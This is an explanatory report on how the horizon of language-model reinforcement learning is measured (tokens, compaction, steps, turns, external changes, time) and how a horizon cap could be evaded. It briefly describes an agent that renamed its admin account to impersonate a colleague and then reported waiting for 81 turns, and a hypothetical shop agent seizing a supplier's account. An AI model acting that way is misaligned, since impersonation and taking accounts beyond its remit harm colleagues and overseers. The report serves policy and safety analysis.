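Language models learn to look ahead to some extent before reinforcement learning begins. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and its score at each position depends only on that prediction. This training also shapes what the model computes for later tokens, even though scoring one prediction at a time seems to set the shortest possible horizon.

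The reason is that a transformer, the standard design for language models, produces hidden states at each position, which are internal numbers it can use again at later positions. The error at position 50 therefore depends partly on what the model computed at position 10. When the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the error at position 50, it also changes the computation at position 10.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much this matters. They distinguished two explanations for why early hidden states contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now that is useful only later. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained models in which errors on later tokens could not adjust earlier hidden states. They called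 this myopic training, although it blocks signals inside the network and does not involve a window on rewards.

They first used an artificial task that made pre-caching valuable. The model read random numbers and usually had only to repeat the current one, but occasionally it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. This was much easier if it had already computed the function for each number as it arrived. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this even when the sum came up at only 1% of positions and about 90% of the stored results went unused. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for one that always answered zero.

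On ordinary text, the difference was small. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a prediction loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, where lower is better. A model that could not use earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier computation remained without pre-caching. In a second set of models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size. Those models are small by current standards, so the importance of pre-caching in today's largest models is uncertain.

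Later studies looked for plans inside larger models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model needs to anticipate the word "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly, while the smallest models always chose "a". The researchers found internal features that represented the planned word. Switching them off made the successful models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them helped models that had failed.

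Hanna and Ameisen used rhyming couplets to test for longer plans. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme "rabbit" in advance and built the line towards it. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but did not shape the rest of the line to reach it. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reported signs of planning for rhymes in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Part of its evidence was that altering a model's internal state to push it towards a different rhyme also changed the words leading up to that rhyme. This method may explain the difference, since a model might build towards a word that researchers have planted but not do so unprompted. Hanna and Ameisen also saw more planning when they planted words.

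How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models that had to find a path through a network prepared much further ahead. Training with human feedback may also increase this preparation. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that a Llama 2 model's next three tokens were easier to predict from its hidden states after chat training than before. The researchers attribute this partly to the chat model writing more predictable text, so it is weak evidence of planning.

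None of this rewards a model for steering events. During next-token training, the next token comes from the dataset whatever the model predicts, so a prediction can't improve the model's score by changing what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model's choice becomes part of the text and gets credit for the result. Even limiting that credit to one token would not remove the model's earlier tendency to look ahead. Nor would it resolve Hanna and Ameisen's concern about unwritten plans, which monitors of the text could miss in a response of any length.

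### How long the traces are

Developers were already training on very long traces in early 2025. Two influential Chinese reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, appeared that January. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) gives 32,000 tokens as the recommended maximum for R1-Distill, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 by reinforcement learning with a context window of 128,000 tokens, and the model's performance kept improving as the window grew. *UloRL* (July 2025) describes training on outputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

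Microsoft AI also reached 128,000 tokens in 2026. It began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per rollout and doubled it in stages, because the model rarely needed long traces while it was still weak. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes search conversations with target lengths of up to 512,000 tokens, but those were recordings of a teacher model at work, not runs in which a model was rewarded for the outcome.

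DeepSeek may have rewarded longer traces than Microsoft AI did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software for reinforcement learning on sequences of a million tokens. The company trained each reasoning mode with its own context window and length penalty, giving the most thorough mode a longer window and a weaker penalty. It tested that mode on reasoning tasks with a window of 384,000 tokens. If the training window was similar, some rewarded traces could have been several times longer than Microsoft AI's.

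*Reasoning Cache* (2026) points out that developers usually don't publish the length they trained on, so outsiders often have to guess. Its researchers estimated the length from where models tend to stop. One Qwen3 model has a context window of 262,144 tokens but almost never reasons for more than 16,000. The researchers suggest that the model's developers trained it to write up to about that length and meant the rest of the window for long inputs. An advertised context window is therefore poor evidence of how long the training episodes were.

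### Delethink: long reasoning in a short context

A developer can also train a model to reason for far longer than its context window allows. Aghajohari and colleagues designed a method called Delethink to reduce the cost of long traces. In a standard transformer, the cost of processing a trace grows roughly with the square of its length, because each new token has to take account of all the earlier ones. Delethink keeps the text in view short by deleting most of it at regular intervals. Their main experiment worked like this:

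1. The model read a math problem and reasoned for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it had not finished, the software cleared the context.
3. The software built a new prompt from the problem, the first 100 tokens of the original reasoning (in case they contained a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens.
4. The model continued for up to 4,000 tokens, and the software repeated the reset.
5. After at most five chunks, a program gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm applied the result to every chunk.

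The first chunk could add 8,000 tokens and each of the other four could add 4,000, for a total of 24,000. The model never had more than about 8,000 tokens of reasoning in its context.

They trained a version of R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters for 1,000 updates. It matched or beat a model trained in the ordinary way with the same 24,000-token budget on three sets of competition problems, and it clearly beat one trained with only 8,000 tokens. The extra reasoning helped even though the model could not see most of it by the end.

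The researchers then allowed 23 chunks, for a total of 96,000 tokens, and trained for another 150 updates. The model reached 49% on the 2024 AIME, with solutions that averaged 36,000 tokens. For traces averaging 94,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that ordinary training would take 27 months on a single H100 chip, compared with 7 months for Delethink.

OpenAI Five used a value function to connect 34-second pieces of play to rewards that came minutes later. Delethink doesn't use one, because it copies the final result to every chunk. In a 96,000-token trace, a token in the first chunk gets credit for the answer in the last chunk, although no single context contains both. Early chunks can contribute to the answer only through the text that the software carries forward, so training rewards the model for ending each chunk with notes that its later reasoning can use.

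A version of the method with chunks of 2,000 tokens learned more slowly and scored lower throughout. Crossword puzzles were also harder for models that had not trained with the method, since they could lose words they had already found. But R1-Distill and two larger models, one with 120 billion parameters, could work in chunks fairly well before any training of this kind. Aghajohari and colleagues take this as a sign that the method would work at larger scales, though they lacked the computing power to train such models.

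### What a token cap would limit

A cap on context length would not have limited Delethink's training to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. To do that, a rule would have to count all the new tokens that share a final reward, however many times the software clears the context. Compaction creates a similar problem in longer agent runs.

Even a cap on total tokens during training might not limit a model's reasoning to that length afterward. Aghajohari and colleagues found that the Delethink model trained with 24,000 tokens kept improving when allowed up to 128,000, and that it needed as many as 140,000 to solve some problems. Models that received ordinary training with 8,000 or 24,000 tokens stopped improving when allowed more than they had been trained with.

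A total cap would reliably limit how much text a model writes before each reward. Training would cost less, people would have less text to check, and the model would get less practice at sustained reasoning. The cap could also push developers to train models that write down less of their thinking, which would give monitors less reasoning to examine.

A token limit would only loosely limit how many decisions the model makes. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from recorded examples, notes that the same token budget covers different numbers of actions in different runs. An agent that uses 100 tokens per command could issue 1,000 commands within 100,000 tokens, while one that reasons for 10,000 tokens before each command could issue about ten.

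A token cap would not limit the delay between an action and its reward. Suppose a developer trains a model to place share orders and scores each one by the price a year later. An order of 50 tokens would fit under almost any cap, but training would reward the model for effects a year away. The same cap might rule out a 200,000-token proof that a program checks as soon as the model finishes.

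## What happens to a length limit when one run is cut into pieces?

A token limit can apply to a single response, to a context window or to a complete run. A response is what the model writes before a tool or a person replies. A context window is all the text the model can take into account at once, including tool results. A complete run covers everything from the start of the task to the final reward. If a run fits in one window, a limit on the window also limits the run. But many developers now divide long runs into pieces that each stay under the limit, and apply the final reward to every piece.

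A hard length limit can ruin training. Tan, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025), in *EARL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play tic-tac-toe, allowing at most 8,192 tokens for a whole game of about three turns. The model wrote more per turn as training went on, and by step 13 whole games were reaching the limit. The software then cut off the model's reasoning, and training collapsed soon afterward. The same limit applied to each response would have allowed about 24,000 tokens per game.

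### CompactionRL step by step

Compaction replaces a long working history with a summary so that a run can continue in the same window. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, made it part of reinforcement learning for coding agents. They trained two open models from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, had a context budget of 64,000 tokens, and GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion, had 80,000. A run works like this:

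1. The agent works on a programming task, and the software adds each response and tool result to its history. No response can exceed 10,240 tokens.
2. When less than 10,240 tokens of the budget remain, the software asks the model for a summary. With a budget of 80,000, this happens at about 70,000 tokens.
3. The model summarizes the original goal, the work so far, unresolved errors and likely next steps.
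4. The software builds a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and, normally, the last two exchanges with the tools. It drops everything else.
5. The agent carries on. The software allows at most three compactions, so a run can fill up to four windows.
6. The run earns one reward, based on whether the finished work is correct. The algorithm applies that reward to every piece, including the summaries.

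The total budget is therefore up to four times the peak length, or 256,000 tokens for the smaller model and 320,000 for the larger one. The amount of new text is somewhat lower, because each later window begins with material carried over from the previous one. A limit of 80,000 tokens per context window would permit both budgets.

The reward crossed from one window to the next, so results in a later window changed the summary the model wrote at the end of an earlier one. Li and colleagues gave no separate reward for a good summary, so a summary could earn credit only through what the agent later did with it. The summaries became longer and more detailed over the course of training when they shared the final reward, and shorter when the researchers left them out of the update.

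### How much credit reaches the first piece

CompactionRL uses PPO with a value function and generalized advantage estimation, which has the settings γ and λ. For speed, the software processes each piece separately and places the final reward at the end of each one. Without a correction, an action in the first piece would be treated as if the task ended with that piece, when it might actually end 200,000 tokens later.

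Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of tokens trained on in all later pieces of the run. If γλ were 0.99999 and 100,000 such tokens followed a piece, the factor would be about 0.37. They call this an approximation because an exact calculation would have to pass prediction errors back from later pieces to earlier ones, which would prevent the software from processing the pieces in parallel. The factor makes the update for an early piece smaller, but it is always positive, so it never changes the sign of an advantage.

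The size of the factor depends on λ, which changes with the length of the response. They set γ to 1 and

λ = 1 − 1/(1.5*l*)

where *l* is the response length in tokens. The final reward is *l* − 1 steps from the first token, so its direct weight there is λ raised to the power *l* − 1. For a response of 1,000 tokens, λ is about 0.99933 and the weight is 0.51. For 100,000 tokens, λ is about 0.9999933 and the weight is again 0.51. It stays close to e^(−2/3), or 0.513, for any long response.

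The window for direct credit therefore grows with the length of the response and has no fixed limit. If λ had stayed at its value for 1,000 tokens, the direct weight on the first of 100,000 tokens would have been about 10⁻²⁹, although the value function could still have carried credit that far.

The paper doesn't specify whether *l* counts one piece or the whole run. In a run of four equal pieces, the direct weight on the first token is 0.51 if *l* is the whole run and 0.07 if it is one piece. Under either reading, making every piece ten times longer would not change the weight.

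### What the longer runs achieved

Li and colleagues tested the models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real faults in software projects, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluations with compaction switched on:

| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
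| GLM-4.7-Flash before this training | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Trained in one window | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| Trained with CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before this training | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained in one window | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained with CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Without the (γλ)ᴺ correction, the larger model's scores fell to 63.0 and 22.5. The researchers also trained that model without compaction in a single window of 160,000 tokens. It solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks when tested in a window of the same size, compared with 66.4% for CompactionRL. The comparison isn't quite even, since four windows of 80,000 tokens hold up to twice as much text as one of 160,000. But it suggests that a developer subject to a per-window limit could get around it with little or no loss in performance.

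Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 can take in 1 million tokens, up from 200,000 for its predecessor. So the developer still had reasons to train across several windows, even with a very large one. The CompactionRL paper doesn't give the budget or the number of compactions for GLM-5.2, so outsiders can't work out from it how long that model's rewarded runs were.

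### Other ways to divide a run

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own coding model in a similar way. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush explain that a training run can be a chain of generations linked by summaries, and that every token the model writes in the chain gets the final reward. They say this lets the model learn from runs much longer than its context window. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

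A shared reward is a noisy measure of any one summary's quality, because so much happens between the summary and the result. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) therefore adds a more local signal. After each compaction, it compares how likely the model's next actions are given the summary with how likely they would have been given the full history. A smaller difference earns the summary a higher score. The comparison stops at the next compaction, so it rewards a summary only for its effects within one piece. But *RECAP* adds this signal to the shared task reward, which still covers the whole run. A per-window limit would restrict credit for summaries only if a developer used the local signal alone.

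Some cuts are accidental. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for training agents inside the software that manages their tools and context. The system joins consecutive model calls into one training sample if their tokens match exactly, but often they don't. For example, the model might write "having" as "h" and "aving", and the software might split it into "hav" and "ing" when preparing the next call. That mismatch starts a new sample, as does a summary or the launch of a subagent, which handles part of the task separately. In the paper's coding experiments, only 36% of runs remained a single sample, and the average run produced 2.4. Every sample received the reward of the run it came from. The effect of a limit on tokens per training sample would therefore depend partly on how the software splits words.

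### Runs that pause and resume

Developers also interrupt runs to save computing time. Some runs take much longer than others, and chips sit idle if the whole batch waits for the slowest. In a partial rollout, the software pauses an unfinished run, updates the model and lets the new version continue from the same point. Unlike compaction, this doesn't require deleting any of the history.

Pausing a run does not end the episode. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the software pauses unfinished runs once it has enough complete ones for a batch, and only complete runs enter the update. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) states that, in its system, an interruption alone does not trigger a final reward or make the unfinished part available for training.

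*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest numbers. Its model solves math problems with a code interpreter, and the reward depends on the final answer, with a bonus for using code in correct solutions. The researchers limited each segment of a run to 24,000 tokens and 24 tool calls, and set separate limits for the complete run. Over three stages of training, they raised the maximum run from 48,000 tokens to 72,000 and then 96,000, divided into two, three and four segments. All three stages would have stayed within a limit of 24,000 tokens per run per training iteration, even though the longest permitted run doubled.

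Several versions of the model can also produce a single run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) cites AReaL, a system that stops runs whenever the model changes and resumes them under the new version. A rule that treated the part produced by each version as a separate episode would undercount the run's length.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with a side effect of this. Its method, a companion to CompactionRL that Z.ai also used for GLM-5.2, drops a token from the update if the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one falls outside a set range. Some early tokens may therefore get no credit, but only because the model has changed, not because the reward came too late.

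### RC3: short contexts in training, full context in use

RC3, short for Rollout Chunking with Context Compression, makes the gap between the length of the window and the length of the run even wider. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed it for research agents that search the web over many turns, sometimes for more than 256,000 tokens. During training, RC3 splits a long run into chunks. At each boundary it keeps the question, the plan from the first step and the last few turns of reasoning, and discards the raw tool results, which make up more than 70% of the tokens. The agent gets the full context back when it is used after training.

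Yang and colleagues report that this nearly matches training on full sequences of 128,000 tokens, at about twice the speed. The reward comes from checking the final answer, so a chunk that ends before the agent answers can only get credit from the answer in a later chunk, as with Delethink's early chunks. RC3's chunk length therefore doesn't measure how far credit travels in training or how much text the finished agent can see.

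### Which wording holds up

A developer can obey a limit per response, per context window, per training sample or per training iteration and still reward the first action for a result several pieces later. A limit on the combined length of all the pieces that share a reward avoids this. To apply it, an auditor would take each reward, find all the pieces of the run whose updates depend on it, and add up their lengths, without restarting the count after a summary or pause.

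| Training setup | Longest piece (tokens) | Everything that shares a reward (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, final stage | 24,000 | up to 96,000 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 32,000 | up to about 128,000 |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash | 64,000 | up to about 256,000 |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | 80,000 | up to about 320,000 |

If everything that shares a reward were limited to a total of 80,000 tokens, Li and colleagues would have had to end each run after one window or score each window without considering what happened in the next.

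The wording of the limit still has to specify whether tool results count. CompactionRL's context budget includes them, but the N in its correction covers only the tokens the model is trained on. If tool results made up 70% of a research agent's 128,000-token run, the model would have written only about 38,000 tokens.

Subagents raise the question of whether a limit should apply to the total number of tokens or to how far each token is from the end of its own subagent's work. If ten subagents each write 20,000 tokens at the same time and share one reward, the total is 200,000, but no token is more than 20,000 tokens from the end of its subagent's work. A limit on the total is stricter and probably easier to check.

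When attempts take place in separate environments, the count should stay within a single attempt, because nothing the model does in one can change the reward in another. Read too literally, the test would count these unrelated attempts together, since an algorithm that uses a group average lets each attempt's reward affect the updates for the others.

Bootstrapping leaves a more serious gap. A developer could treat each window as its own episode and add a value estimate, which predicts later reward, at the cutoff. No two windows would share an observed reward, but credit would still pass from later windows to earlier ones, as it did in OpenAI Five. The limit therefore has to cover windows linked by a value estimate as well as those that share a reward.

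## Do environment steps measure the horizon better than tokens?

An environment step seems closer than a token to what a horizon cap is meant to restrict. Even when a token limit covers every linked piece of a run, most of the text it counts changes nothing outside the model. *CAPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, formally models the environment as advancing once per complete action, however many tokens the action takes to write.

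Each step lets the model change something, see the result and build on it. A plan to gather resources usually needs several steps. The shop agent has to take over the supplier's account and see that this worked before it can use the account. A step count is also steadier than a token count, because summarizing the history or splitting words into tokens differently doesn't change how many commands the agent ran.

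But developers choose what counts as a step, and that choice can change the number of steps by a factor of hundreds even when the agent does the same things.

### What counts as one step

In video games, the same number of steps can cover very different lengths of play. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) describes the standard practice of holding each action for four frames. Some researchers have held one action for as many as 180 frames, or three seconds. A cap of 1,000 steps would cover 17 seconds of play if the agent chose an action every frame, 67 seconds if it chose every four frames, and 50 minutes if it chose every 180. Published counts are often ambiguous too. *Go-Explore* (2019) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a paper has counted all the game's frames or only those on which the agent acted, and the two figures usually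 differ by a factor of four.

Repeating each action for longer does not necessarily weaken the incentive to pursue distant rewards. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) shows that repeating each action for *d* frames is equivalent to a new decision problem with discount factor γᵈ. At γ = 0.99 per frame, a reward 180 frames away keeps 16% of its weight, whether those frames make up 180 steps or one. Agents learned substantially better policies on many Atari games when they repeated actions, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues attribute part of the gain to there being fewer decisions before a reward. A developer who repeated actions for longer to get under a step cap might therefore make distant rewards easier to learn. This won't work everywhere, since in some tasks a single unwanted repetition would be catastrophic.

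For language models, the usual way to do more in one step is to write code. A model that can rename only one file per tool call needs 1,000 steps to rename 1,000 files, but a model that can run a script needs one.

Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, compared two versions of an agent that used GPT-6 Astra to control simulated robots. One called each operation, such as closing the gripper, as a separate tool. The other wrote short programs that could carry out several operations, check the results and retry. On the tasks that both versions solved, the agent called the model an average of 17.0 times with separate tools and 8.7 times with programs. Across all tasks, programs raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%. Each attempt had a limit of 40 model calls, or 100 for one group of multi-part tasks, but this limit did not restrict the number of robot operations.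 Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small open model to write such programs, so a step cap that counted model calls would already miss much of what the agent does in some training runs.

Counting environment steps can miss even more activity when an agent uses subagents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a system in which the main agent oversees 15 steps while up to 300 subagents carry out as many as 4,000. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a training method in which developers update only the main agent and treat the subagents' outputs as observations. For the training update, a subagent's whole run is then part of a single step.

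Some step limits exclude certain actions. The limit in *UltraHorizon* (2025), a test of agents on long exploration tasks, doesn't count checking the current state, taking notes or running Python.

### Ninety-eight actions and two changes

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which most steps did nothing. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes without the agent having copied anything.

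The run contained 98 agent actions but only two changes to anything outside the agent, the renamed account and the misdirected message. Wang and colleagues consider those two changes the important part. They list seven components of a run's horizon:

- loop iterations
- tool calls
- tokens
- elapsed time
- external mutations, meaning changes to outside systems
- participating agents
- sessions

They conclude that no single step count defines a long task. In this run, the count depended heavily on the software. If the chat system had offered a command that waits for a reply, one action could have replaced the 81 turns of waiting, and the agent would have done the same damage.

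They also distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run actually reaches. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run is often a sign of error.

A cap has to apply to the realized horizon, because the training update credits the actions the model took. But the realized horizon on a given task shrinks as models improve. Under a cap of 50 steps, a model that needed 80 steps for the twenty-operation task would never finish it or receive the reward. A better model would finish it in 20 steps, so the same cap would permit training on harder tasks each year.

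Capping the required horizon instead would miss the behavior that worries supporters of a cap. When an agent takes over an account it doesn't need, it adds steps to the run but doesn't change how many steps the task requires.

### The same count in different settings

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines the required horizon as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete the task. In its example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price and checking out. An agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one part of a simple task is still doing a short task. But this minimum depends on the tools available, since a shop with a single ordering command would reduce it from eight actions to one.

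They built longer tasks by extending or combining short ones, and collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models from 2025. Success on websites collapsed after very few added subtasks, while on operating-system and database tasks the models kept moderate success rates for longer. Success with a pair of simulated robot arms fell steeply from the start, as these percentages for four increasing task lengths show:

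| Model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 model | 92.6 | 40.7 | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 | 96.3 | 25.9 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

These figures measure ability, not what training rewards, and some varied a lot between repeated runs. They still make it doubtful that one step limit would mean the same thing across domains. The lengths also count subtasks, and the number of actions per subtask varies. For example, one extra level typically added one or two permission checks to an operating-system task and could add two or three filtering operations to a database task.

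Counting exchanges with the environment also fails to distinguish long robot tasks from short ones. The model wrote its whole plan in one response, and the simulator then carried it out, so every robot task counted as one step.

The research literature doesn't settle which count to use. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, complains that researchers use a few central terms "so loosely" that another survey could add to the confusion. It separates three properties that papers often conflate: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take into account at once, and whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. But it defines a horizon as a count of "sequential decisions, actions, or environment interactions", and these can give different totals. A script that renames 1,000 files, for example, could be one decision and 1,000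 actions.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found five quantities that "long horizon" can refer to, including the number of milestones and the amount of earlier history the model can see. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) defines an "effective action horizon" as the total number of tokens generated, which would make steps and tokens the same measure.

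### Counting turns

A turn is one reply from the model plus whatever the software returns before the next reply. Turns are easy to count from a log, but their number depends as much on the model's habits as on the task.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, tested this on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. They told the agent how many turns it had, stopped it after that many, and looked for the smallest limit under which either of two models could pass. Of the 296 automatically generated tasks that the agent could solve, 278 (94%) needed three turns or fewer. In two of the collections, a model could pass nearly nine in ten tasks by issuing every command in its first message, without reading any output. In one of those collections, Gemini had taken a median of eight turns on tasks that needed a median of one.

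A cap of three turns would therefore have allowed almost all of these tasks. It would also have encouraged packing more commands into each message. Developers can move a great deal of activity inside a turn, where a turn count doesn't measure it.

### Counting external changes

Counting only changes to the outside world would reduce the 98-action run to two changes. This count leaves out reasoning, waiting and repeated checks, and it stays the same whether a script or a series of separate calls makes the changes.

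The difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes between sending a request, making a lasting change and achieving the effect the task required. Suppose an agent sends a payment, gets no confirmation and sends it again. It has made two requests and perhaps two payments, but the task required only one payment.

It is also unclear whether reading information should count as an external change. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools by whether they only compute a result, read information, make changes that can be corrected, or make changes that can't be undone. A web search would be a read, so it would add nothing to a count of external changes. *Cordon* (2026), which describes a system for holding back or undoing agents' actions, treats any network request as an external effect because the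 request makes information visible outside. A research agent that ran 200 searches would have made no external changes by the first definition and 200 by the second.

Labelling each tool in advance would help, but people may not agree on the labels. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, drafted labels for how far the actions of 536 tools can be undone. Their labels differed from the ones supplied with the tools in 118 of the 481 cases they could compare.

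Even with perfect labels, the count would not measure how large the changes are or whether they build on each other. Correcting a typo on a web page and emptying a bank account each count as one change. A hundred unrelated changes count the same as a hundred that build on each other, although only the second set needs a long plan.

### Counting steps that depend on earlier ones

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing a hundred independent file renames with a database migration. The renames involve more work. The migration may have fewer stages, but each builds on the one before, from the data structure to the storage, the interface and the programs that use it.

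Huang and colleagues call the number of turns that must happen in sequence the task's depth. Their definition is

D* = min over π of max over *e* of n(π, *e*)

Here π is a strategy, *e* is one of the starting states that the agent can't tell apart before it acts, and n is the number of turns the strategy needs to succeed. The depth is the number of turns the best strategy needs in the least favorable starting state. If one script can handle every possible file name, the renames have a depth of one. If each error message reveals a fault that the agent could not have predicted, every fault adds at least one turn.

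Of the three refinements, this one comes closest to what supporters of a cap care about, because a plan to gain something and use it later is a chain of dependent steps. Some evidence suggests that depth captures difficulty that the amount of work does not. On 105 tasks from collections that people had written or checked, Huang and colleagues found that other models did worse on deeper tasks even after controlling for the amount of work (a rank correlation of −0.31). Once they controlled for depth, the number of turns had no clear relation to success.

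*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Each doubling of the number of dependent steps cut an agent's odds of success by about a third, and padding the context with extra text did not clearly change that rate. Putting all the operations into a single prompt didn't slow the decline either. Performance therefore tracked the number of dependent operations, but an environment-step count would have recorded all of them as one step in the single-prompt version.

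Depth is hard to use as a limit, though. Huang and colleagues can estimate it only by running models repeatedly, and they get no estimate for a task that no model solves. When they added a second model, the estimate fell for 25% of the existing tasks they ran it on. A more capable model might write one script that handles more of the possible outcomes, which would lower the estimate again. Depth also measures only the horizon that a task requires, so it leaves out any optional detour an agent takes to gain power.

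Moonshot AI uses an easier count to compute. *Kimi K2.5* defines "critical steps" as the main agent's steps plus, at each stage, the steps of the subagent that runs longest. If the main agent takes one step to launch three subagents, and they take 10, 20 and 40 steps, the total is 71 steps but only 41 critical steps. This counts steps that happened one after another, even if the later ones didn't depend on the earlier ones. Moonshot limits critical steps in training to encourage parallel work, so a horizon cap in the same unit would probably encourage larger teams of agents.

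### One action with distant effects

All three refinements can miss an action whose effects arrive long after the agent stops. Suppose an agent that manages office space signs a ten-year lease that the company can't cancel, and the developer scores the agent on the company's costs over the next two years. These are the counts for the lease and three other imaginary runs:

| Run | Turns | External changes | Dependent steps | Time until the reward |
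|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script renames 100 files | 1 | 100 | 1 | seconds |
| The agent renames 100 files one at a time | 100 | 100 | 1 | minutes |
| The agent fixes 40 faults, each hidden by the one before | 40 | 40 | 40 | an hour |
| The agent signs the lease | 1 | 1 | 1 | two years |

The lease has the lowest count in every column except the last. A cap of ten dependent steps would rule out the hour of repairs and permit the lease, even though only the lease is rewarded for its effects over the following year. Labelling the lease as irreversible wouldn't fix this, because the label shows whether anyone can undo the action, while the incentive depends on which of its later effects the developer includes in the reward.

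## Does elapsed time measure the horizon better?

The ten-year lease is a single action, so it passes every step limit even though its reward comes two years later. A limit on elapsed time might catch it. Timestamps are easy to record, and people who worry about long-range planning usually describe it in days and years. But at least four clocks could apply to the same training, and their readings can differ by a factor of thousands.

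Suppose a developer trains a model to write grant applications. The model's running time is 20 minutes per application, while a skilled person would need two weeks. The reward is the funder's decision, which arrives after a feedback delay of six months. If another model plays the funder in a simulation, six months still pass inside the simulation, but the reward arrives within seconds. A one-day cap would then permit this training if it applied to running time or feedback delay, and forbid it if it applied to simulated time or the time a person would need.

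### Running time

Developers already limit running time, because computing costs money and agents get stuck. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an open model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, without access to the original code. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for reinforcement learning from start to finish. They trained the model in stages instead:

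1. The model imitated recordings of Claude 4.5 Sonnet doing such tasks. The recordings were too long for its context window, so the researchers split them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each one.
2. Reinforcement learning began with a timeout of two hours. When the time ran out, the software stopped the agent, and a judge model scored the code against a detailed rubric.
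3. The software split each run into overlapping pieces, as before, and the algorithm updated the model on all of them.
4. The researchers raised the timeout to four hours and then to six.

These are the model's average scores on PaperBench, a test with 20 papers to reproduce:

| Stage of training | Score |
|---|---|
| Before the long recordings | 38.63 |
| After imitating the long recordings | 55.92 |
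| Reinforcement learning, two-hour timeout | 57.29 |
| Four-hour timeout | 58.65 |
| Six-hour timeout | 62.59 |

Imitation produced the largest gain and also raised the model's average running time on the test from 1.5 hours to 8.9. A six-hour cap on reinforcement learning would not have prevented the longer runs, because the imitation stage came first. The later gains may not all come from longer timeouts, since each stage built on the training before it.

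Here the timeout does limit which results count. The algorithm compares runs with one another and uses no value estimate, so an experiment that would have succeeded in the seventh hour earns no reward. The paper's notation doesn't make clear whether the judge scores the code once or as it stood at the end of each piece, so the real horizon could be shorter than the timeout. But Liu and colleagues describe judging as starting when the runs time out, which suggests a single score.

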